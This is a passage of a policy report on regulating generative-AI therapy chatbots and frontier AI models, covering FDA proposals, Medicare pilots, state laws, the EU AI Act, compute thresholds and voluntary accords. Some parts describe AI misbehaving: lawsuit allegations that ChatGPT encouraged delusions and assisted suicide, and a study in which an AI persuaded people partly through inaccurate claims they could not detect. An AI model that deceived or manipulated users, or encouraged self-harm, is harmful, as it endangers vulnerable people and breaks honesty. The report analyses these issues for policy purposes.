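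Ash, an app from Slingshot AI, is a harder case because its maker built a language model for psychology but offers the app as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems. The psychologist Thomas Hull told the committee on Slingshot's behalf that such products can remain low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that wellness can't be separated from treatment, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. That was also true of Woebot's users, but Woebot was scripted, which limited the mistakes it could make.

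### The committee's hypothetical chatbot

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that imitates a human therapist. The chatbot is a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depressive disorder who is sometimes tearful because of growing stress and has consistently refused therapy. A clinician prescribes the chatbot for the patient to use alone at home.

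Even this version goes beyond the existing behavioral therapy device type, whose labels must warn that the software is not a standalone therapy, so it would probably need a De Novo request and its own special controls.

Members thought the chatbot could shorten waits and reach people in rural areas. They worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice, treat some groups worse than others or change its behavior after an update. They also worried about overuse and dependence. The older apps had almost the opposite problem, because they struggled to keep patients interested. Bradley Karlin, of the federal research agency ARPA-H, told the committee that insurers feared generative AI tools would hold people's attention without improving their health.

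The FDA then asked what would change if the company widened the product's use.

| Version | What members wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Comparison with more than a waiting list; measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms; the rate of missed safety events; early trials under a clinician's oversight |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Use for mild depression only; results as good as with supervision; a way to verify the diagnosis; long-term safety data |
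| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; ability to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomized trials; a way to stop or call in a human |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions | All of this to a very high standard, plus years of further research |
| Prescription, for patients aged 21 and under | Large pediatric trials; continuous clinician oversight; strict limits on use |

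Members wanted the company to watch for declining performance, excessive use and gradual expansion into purposes the FDA had not reviewed after the product launched. Patients and clinicians would need a clear way to report harm. Several members also wanted the label to identify the underlying model.

The minutes record few open disputes among committee members, but the invited speakers and public commenters disagreed sharply. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented a randomized trial in which Therabot, a chatbot his team had built, strongly reduced symptoms. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes a study of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating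 disorders. The comparison group was on a waiting list, a design that committee members considered inadequate, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show how much the therapy itself contributed.

They also disagreed about who should check software that keeps changing. Jacobson wanted developers to test their own products continually, with the FDA auditing the process. Two speakers from MIT wanted independent researchers to have direct access to the models. Zuckerman thought it was close to impossible for an understaffed agency to evaluate a constantly changing system. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should address drifting performance before authorization, because it too often leaves investigation until after approval.

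Abrams also warned that a company could use FDA authorization to defend itself when an injured patient sues. Jacobson thought developers should bear most of the responsibility for harm their tools cause directly. Andrew Trister of Verily said liability now usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, such as a clinic. Participants at the meeting didn't settle who should be liable.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

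On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change policy.

The paper proposes judging the risk of each software function on two scales. The first is what the function does, which ranges from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In FDA examples cited by Innolitics, recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency room is high-risk, although both functions only give information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously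 starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would look beyond the wording of an output. An instruction would still count as an instruction if the software added "talk to your doctor." Reviewers would also consider how a long conversation might realistically develop, since a chat that begins with breathing exercises could end with advice to stop taking a medicine. This approach is much stricter than the wellness policy, under which changing a few words can remove an app from FDA oversight, but it applies only to products that are already devices.

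A chatbot can't be tested on every possible conversation, so the FDA borrows from the way medicine trains and licenses doctors, who aren't tested on every possible patient either. A company would first run benchmarks, which are standard tests that need no patients. These would check, for example, whether the product recognizes an emergency, stays within its role when a user tries to manipulate it, and performs equally well for people with different accents and levels of literacy. A product that sent every user to the emergency room would also fail.

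The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, by one or more of five methods:

- running the product on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside real care
- testing it with trained actors
- having independent clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) explains why therapy chatbots can't easily use the first two. Each reply affects what the patient says next, so a recorded conversation stops making sense once a different model is answering.

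The most consequential idea in the paper is a trade the FDA is considering, in which it would accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the product more closely afterward. The law firm WSGR lists three forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly favors the trade because the cost of trials can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Better Therapeutics was nearly an example of this. However, *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the agency has offered a similar trade before and has been reluctant to make it in practice.

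Monitoring can catch some of these problems, such as a model that starts to miss suicidal messages after an update, which no trial of the earlier version could have shown. It is much worse at showing whether the treatment works, because patients who improve might have improved anyway. A company that replaced its trial with monitoring could therefore collect extensive data on its product and still not know whether it helps patients.

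The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a product with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action urged the agency to do so because many rural patients face a wait of months. On that view, a waiting list is a realistic control group, though the committee had wanted something stronger. A waiting-list trial can show that patients are better off with the chatbot than with nothing, but not that they need this chatbot rather than a cheaper one.

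Most companies will build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company controls and can change. The FDA would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone. It suggests that model developers voluntarily submit confidential files with information such as training data, known failures in health care and how they will give notice of updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. A file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It is doubtful that anyone would submit one, since the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

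The largest omission in the FDA's discussion paper, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is that it doesn't explain which functions are devices. The FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the ways people use generative AI in health care may fall outside the paper's focus. A general chatbot could therefore give the chest-pain advice that the FDA ranks as high-risk without being subject to the framework.

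The paper also does not match positions on the two scales to the existing device classes or to specific amounts of evidence. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do all this, the problem that ended Pre-Cert. Covington, another law firm, thinks formal policy could be months or years away, because the agency took years to get from a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices to its main guidance.

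### TEMPO and ACCESS reverse the old order

Pear had to gather evidence, get authorization and then look for someone to pay. Two linked federal programs now let a few companies take these steps in nearly the reverse order. ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment experiment, pays providers for improving the health of patients with certain chronic conditions. TEMPO, an FDA pilot, lets selected companies supply devices for that care that the agency has not authorized.

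Under TEMPO, the FDA uses enforcement discretion over requirements that normally apply before sale, including authorization. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists what companies must provide in return: data showing that the device is adequately safe, support for a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit, a plan to monitor results, and a timetable for applying for authorization. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. The permission covers only care under ACCESS, so a company can't use it to sell the product elsewhere.

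| | Pear's apps in early 2022 | A TEMPO product for depression in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA position | Authorized | Unauthorized, under enforcement discretion |
| Evidence of benefit before sale | Clinical data | Reasonable expectation |
| Payer | Any insurer that agreed | Medicare, through ACCESS |
| Price | $1,353 on average per paid prescription | Up to $180 for the first year of care |

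The first-year figure of $180 comes from Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’*, which gives $90 for an optional follow-on period. Both figures include the patient's share, which CMS sets at 20%, so Medicare pays at most $144 for the first year. According to Mondaq's *Access Granted*, CMS pays half of the money in monthly installments and withholds the rest until the end of the year. A provider can receive all of the withheld money if at least half of its patients reach their targets. If the withholding applies to Medicare's share, a provider can count on only about $6 a month from Medicare for each patient during the year.

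For depression and anxiety, the targets are based on standard symptom questionnaires. According to ArentFox Schiff's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, a patient counts as a success if they reach a set level or improve by a meaningful amount within 12 months. As with the Massachusetts contract for reSET-O, there is no comparison group, so Medicare could pay for recoveries that would have happened anyway, although at these prices it can't lose much on each patient.

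The low price also strongly favors automation, because a provider that relied on human therapists could not offer many sessions for $180 a year. CMS plans to add substance use disorder to ACCESS in 2027, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026). That would give addiction software a possible Medicare route that did not exist when Pear was selling reSET.

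### Unpacked, an AI therapist under TEMPO

By late August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies for TEMPO. On August 27, one of them, Limbic, began offering a service called Unpacked to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. An AI voice agent calls patients for scheduled 20-minute CBT sessions. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that the service works even on a landline and that Limbic is waiving patients' share of the cost. Limbic set up its own medical group, whose clinicians review sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over treatment.

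The language model doesn't talk to patients unchecked. Limbic surrounds it with what it calls a cognitive layer, a set of smaller models and rules:

1. The layer screens each message for risk and passes dangerous ones to a human.
2. It estimates the patient's state of mind, chooses a CBT technique and gives the language model narrow instructions.
3. It checks the draft reply for safety and for whether the model followed the instructions.
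4. The voice agent speaks the reply.

Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and frail patients over 80. Patients must also speak English, according to MedTech Dive. These exclusions lower the risk considerably, but a patient with depression can become suicidal after enrolling, so the service still has to detect suicidal thoughts during treatment.

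Innolitics reports an F1 score of 0.69, out of a possible 1, for the part of the layer that detects risk. An F1 score combines the share of flagged messages that were truly risky with the share of risky messages that were flagged. If the two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three risky messages in ten. The real rate could be higher or lower, and clinicians provide a further check. But the committee had asked specifically for the rate of missed safety events, which an F1 score doesn't give.

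The main published evidence is *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, a randomized trial in *Nature Medicine*. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) assigned 227 volunteers to a single session with a licensed human therapist, a bare language model or the same model with Limbic's layer. The volunteers had problems such as low mood or worry but did not report being at risk of harming themselves. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts for skill in CBT on a standard scale, without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

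Sessions with the layer scored 4.5 on average, compared with 3.2 for the bare models, and also scored higher than sessions with human therapists. The layer brought all four language models tested to a similar level, which is useful evidence for a device maker whose supplier may replace the model at any time. Some of the four, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, were already old when Unpacked launched, so the gap might differ with current models.

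The comparison with humans is less impressive than it sounds. There were only six therapists, and everyone communicated by text, according to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*. Typing probably suits a language model better than a therapist used to hearing a patient's voice. The volunteers rated the humans and the AI about equally. Unpacked also works by phone, which the trial did not test.

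More importantly, the trial measured the quality of a session, not whether anyone recovered. A competent session should make recovery more likely. But a better score on EndeavorRx's attention test should also make homework easier, and parents saw no clear advantage from the game. Limbic also reports that 52% of people with the most exposure to its layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. However, people who were already improving may have kept using the app, and some were also seeing a human therapist. In a randomized trial with 540 adults, people given Limbic's app used it much more than the other group used CBT workbooks, but overall symptoms improved about as much in both groups.

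The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), published when the agency chose the first company, states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses in question. Innolitics goes further, concluding from Limbic's admission to TEMPO that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. A patient who hears that the FDA "selected" Unpacked could easily think the agency had found it effective.

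### State laws and lawsuits

States can regulate therapy chatbots without deciding whether they are medical devices, because states license therapists and enforce consumer protection law. In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and forbids them to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000. Read literally, the law seems to prohibit a service like Unpacked, even though clinicians supervise it. A Nevada law passed the same year bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

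These laws share some of the wording problems in the FDA's rules. The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so it may have little effect on a general assistant that people use as a therapist without the company's encouragement.

Lawsuits can address what a chatbot actually told people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states don't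 have to show that ChatGPT is a medical device, but they must prove their allegations, and their suits come after the alleged harm.

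## Proposals and laws that classify AI by use, capability or developer

Legislators who want rules in place before anyone has grounds to sue have to decide which AI systems the rules will cover. Most laws and proposals classify systems by what people use them for, how capable they are, or who built them. A fourth idea, approval before release, concerns what a company must do once the rules cover it, so it still needs one of the other tests to determine which companies must seek approval.

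### By use: the European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts many AI systems by purpose. Its high-risk list covers eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one.

The best argument for regulating AI by use is that the same mistake does much more harm in some settings than in others. A model that misreads a document is a nuisance when it summarizes a novel, but it can keep someone from getting a job when it ranks applicants. Rules about use put the burden where the harm occurs and leave developers free to experiment with the underlying technology. The US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued on similar grounds that governments should regulate harmful uses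 of AI and not its development.

The Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", a concept much like the FDA's intended use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents determine that purpose. A company that sells a tool for ranking résumés is therefore covered, while a company that sells a general assistant usually isn't, even if some managers ask it to rank résumés. The EU has closed part of this gap by giving the provider's duties to any business that gives a general system a high-risk purpose.

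Those duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs, arranging human oversight and testing accuracy. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance. Outside bodies mainly check certain biometric systems and products that already required an outside check. A provider can argue that its system does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications into folders, and so poses no significant risk. That exemption does not cover systems that build profiles of people.

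The Act's rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, and its rules for regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. So the best-known law that classifies AI by use has not yet been tested on most of the systems it was written for.

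### By capability or computing power

A list of uses can miss a model whose capabilities make it dangerous almost regardless of who uses it. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a separate category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete ideas on which industry and government mostly agree. They don't agree on its name or boundary. "Frontier model" is the usual term, but the EU calls its version "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

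Most of these laws use computing power as a stand-in for capability. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, makes the best case for this. Among models of a given type, those trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Computation is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold exempts small developers, who can't afford training runs that large. CSET still warns against relying on computation alone.

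The measure is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common approximation for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a third of the 10²⁶ that California and New York use, so the same model can be in the special category in the EU but not in those states.

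The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Providers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

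California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report on those risks when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents. The law does not require an outside audit. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

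**New York.** The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended law uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

California and New York have thus added a test of the developer's revenue to a test of the model. This spares small firms the heavier duties, but revenue is a strange measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has nothing on sale yet could train one of the world's most capable models and owe only the lighter duties.

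Training computation may also be becoming a less reliable guide to capability. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), it worked well while companies improved models mainly by expanding the first and largest stage of training. That took scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track, and the results were roughly predictable. But a developer can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to training computation, or train a small model on a large one's answers, which may transfer much of the ability with a fraction of the computation.

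Legislators can update a threshold, but some laws make this easier than others. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and that the Commission can amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes over time and is based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question.

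A definition based on capability would be closer to what legislators care about, but harder to apply. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, but it has to build and test the model to find out whether it helps people make biological weapons. A weak test may miss an ability that a determined user would find, and a capability threshold gives companies some reason to test less thoroughly. So computation may remain useful for deciding which models need testing, even if it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

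### By developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Financial regulation already works partly this way, since bank supervisors examine the whole institution without waiting for it to launch a new type of loan. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

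The argument for regulating AI developers is that many of the risks come from how a company behaves and not from any single model. A laboratory may store its models carelessly, ignore employees' warnings or use a powerful system internally for months before selling it. A law about released models could miss all of that. A law about the developer can also still apply when the technology changes. If the trigger is, for example, a company's annual spending on AI research, the law covers the company whether it spends the money on larger training runs or on longer computation when the model is used.

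Ball and Ramakrishnan want a company's size to determine whether it is regulated. A regulated developer would then have to provide evidence about its conduct, such as how it assesses risks, secures its models and decides what to release. The FDA reasoned similarly in its Pre-Cert pilot, but it wanted to offer well-run companies lighter review.

The obvious weakness of a spending limit is that it can miss a small company with a very capable model. Such a company is less likely at the frontier of AI than in most industries because large training runs are expensive, but copying an existing advance is much cheaper than making it. A company might also divide its work among affiliates or partners to stay below the limit. Legislators can deal with affiliates by adding their spending together, as California does with revenue. Independent partners are harder to deal with, especially if one trains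 the model and another adapts it.

### Approval before release

None of the laws above generally makes a company wait for a government agency's permission before releasing a model. The FDA does make companies wait, and several researchers have asked whether an AI agency should do the same.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government grants a license based at least partly on the results. Their paper is at least as much a warning as a proposal. They see a poor fit in four places:

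- It is difficult to say what the product is. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can modify a model, connect it to other software or offer it for thousands of purposes.
- Regulators don't know all the ways AI could cause harm, let alone how likely each one is, so they can't be sure which experiments to require.
- Harm may spread from one system or user to others, while a drug mostly affects the person who takes it.
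- Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying one system, so it is unclear who should apply.

Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could ease some of these problems. Approval is therefore a goal to work towards, and Congress could not simply copy the FDA's system.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more sympathetic. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, started the project in 2023, when calls for review before sale were growing. The report mainly argues that such review makes the manufacturer prove its product before selling it, as its chapter *What Does the FDA Do?* explains. If the government acts only after harm, an agency with few staff has to find the problem and build a case, and people who can't attract attention may get no redress.

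Another AI Now chapter, *Lessons from the FDA Model*, argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected efficacy, and that regulators need to judge the two together. This is sensible for a product like a résumé-ranking tool, since an unfair tool that also fails to find good employees has no benefit to weigh against its harm. It is less clear what efficacy would mean for a general model. A drug company can show that a pill lowers blood pressure, but a developer whose customers use one model for tax returns, poetry and chemistry would have to prove an enormous number of claims or choose a few that don't represent most of the model's use.

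The institute also has doubts about FDA-style intervention. It devotes a chapter to the challenges, and calls establishing efficacy a complex task even for drugs. It says its comparison is mostly with drugs, and refers readers interested in devices to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which applies the FDA's methods to foundation models. People who call for "an FDA for AI" don't always say whether they mean an agency modeled on drug approval or one modeled on 510(k) device clearance. The first would expect new trials for each new product, while the second might let a developer cite its previous model as a predicate.

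The most detailed of these plans is *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approval only for the largest AI projects. A company would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment. The first permission covers models that could cause harm inside the laboratory, which approval at the point of sale would miss. But the regulator would have no model to test at that stage, so its decision would depend on plans, computation and the results of earlier systems. *Certified Safe* recommends preparing first, with three urgent steps that would make approval feasible and four more that should be well advanced before an agency applies it to frontier models.

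If models needed approval at release, a company could keep a model for its own staff or describe a major new model as an update to an approved one. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns finished medical devices, not the general models on which they are built.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The latest federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers companies that agreed to it. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. The accord singles out especially capable systems because its text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models. The term "super intelligence" in its name doesn't indicate that focus, since Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

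Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
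4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a schedule it had agreed with the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a first compliance review by the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December 31 deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

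Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms similarly. Each company hires its own auditor, and no government agency gains the power to hold back a model when the findings are bad. An audit can still be useful without a law behind it, particularly if the auditor has good access and the board reads the report. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

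The executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules are legally binding on its members. In the version Lawfare describes, all frontier developers would have to follow the rules, so none could opt out by not signing. The body would enforce the rules directly, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. Lawfare argues that both risks depend on how the government designs the body's leadership and supervision.

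### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, who runs the accord signatory Anthropic, wants legislation to go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

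The speed limit is the most unusual part because it depends on what a developer does with a model before anyone buys it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios column, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. The aim is to prevent models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

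Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". That trigger moves as models improve, so it won't go out of date as a threshold based on a fixed amount of computation would. But someone has to decide which models count, and under the voluntary version Anthropic does. Amodei rejects a general halt to AI development and wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

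David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argues that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies that build models for businesses. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported in September that Sacks also considered fears of AI exaggerated.

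The strength of the objection depends on the trigger. A small firm that adapts an existing model would fall far below 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue, so it would avoid the main costs of a law with California's thresholds. The wait would mostly delay whichever company was ahead, so it would be a poor way for a leader to protect itself. The objection is more reasonable if Congress defines "frontier" loosely, or if the largest laboratories help write tests that only they can afford to run.

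Amodei has little support in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House might not welcome it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

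### What each approach requires

| Approach | What triggers the rules | Evidence owed | Who checks | How a company could stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use: EU high-risk list | Offering AI for a listed purpose or in certain regulated products | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight, accuracy tests | Usually the company; outside bodies for some biometrics and products | Offer a general tool, or argue that the task is narrow |
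| Capability: EU systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The EU's AI Office | Train below the line, rebut the presumption or avoid the EU market |
| Computation and revenue: SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk reports, incident reports | State agencies and attorneys general | Train below the line; low revenue avoids the fullest duties |
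| Developer: entity-based statute | Company size, such as spending on AI research | Proof of safe conduct across the company | A regulator or auditor, depending on the statute | Stay small or divide work among partners |
| Approval before release | Seeking to release a covered model, or to train one under *Certified Safe* | Experiments showing safety, and perhaps benefit | A government agency, in advance | Keep the model in-house or call it an update |
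| White House accord | Signing | Working controls, audits and board reports | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | Don't sign |
| Amodei's outline | A model at the frontier, including its use in research | Risk assessments and test results, then a wait | Auditors, embedded evaluators and the government | Depends on how the law defines the frontier |

Suppose a startup with no revenue trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and uses it only to help design its next model. The EU's high-risk list doesn't apply, because the startup isn't offering the model for a listed purpose. The training run used five times the EU's computation threshold, but most of the duties would probably not apply until the startup put the model on the European market. California's and New York's laws wouldn't cover it. A law based on research spending might cover it, and so might the training gate in *Certified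 Safe*. Amodei's wait would apply only if the model counted as frontier. If the startup dropped its research and sold a small résumé-ranking tool in Europe instead, only the high-risk list, of all these laws and proposals, would be likely to cover it.

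## Which lessons apply to AI that is dangerous because it is capable

The history of prescription digital therapeutics suggests seven lessons about regulatory categories. Some hold for capability risk, such as the danger from a model that can break into computer networks. Others don't, and in some cases the opposite is true.

### Permission to sell is not proof of worth

The FDA cleared reSET-O, but that didn't settle whether an insurer should pay about $1,200 for it. Buyers of the apps still needed to know how much good they did. Permission also leaves a question open for capable AI, but since few people doubt that leading models work, the question is how much harm they could do. More proof of effectiveness doesn't answer that, and for some abilities it suggests the model could do more harm.

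Persuasion is one of those abilities. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues, and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

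| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

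If a treatment app had beaten trained professionals like this, its maker would have taken the result to insurers. A charity might welcome an AI this persuasive, but so might a fraudster. The FDA asks whether a treatment's effect is large enough to justify its risks. For persuasive AI, a large effect is itself the risk, so a regulator might want to check that the effect is small enough.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less, since inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making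 things up.

The researchers published their data but withheld nearly all the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. Leaving trials unpublished was a fault in the therapeutics industry, but there is a decent reason for secrecy when a capability is dangerous, although it leaves outsiders with less to check.

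The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, unlike most voters. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for fraud, because the effect has to last only until the victim sends the money.

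### The buyer no longer acts as a second check

Insurers sometimes refused apps for poor reasons, but they had the right incentive, because they would have lost money on a useless product. That incentive doesn't protect people from AI that is dangerous because it is capable. A political campaign that buys a persuasive model gains from it, while any false claims harm voters. The campaign still checks whether the model works, but doing so leads it to choose a more persuasive and therefore more dangerous one.

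Suppose a regulator misses 30% of bad products and an insurer misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, adding the insurer's check cuts the share of bad products that get through from 30% to 6% (0.30 × 0.20).

| Checks | Bad products that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 30 |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 6 |
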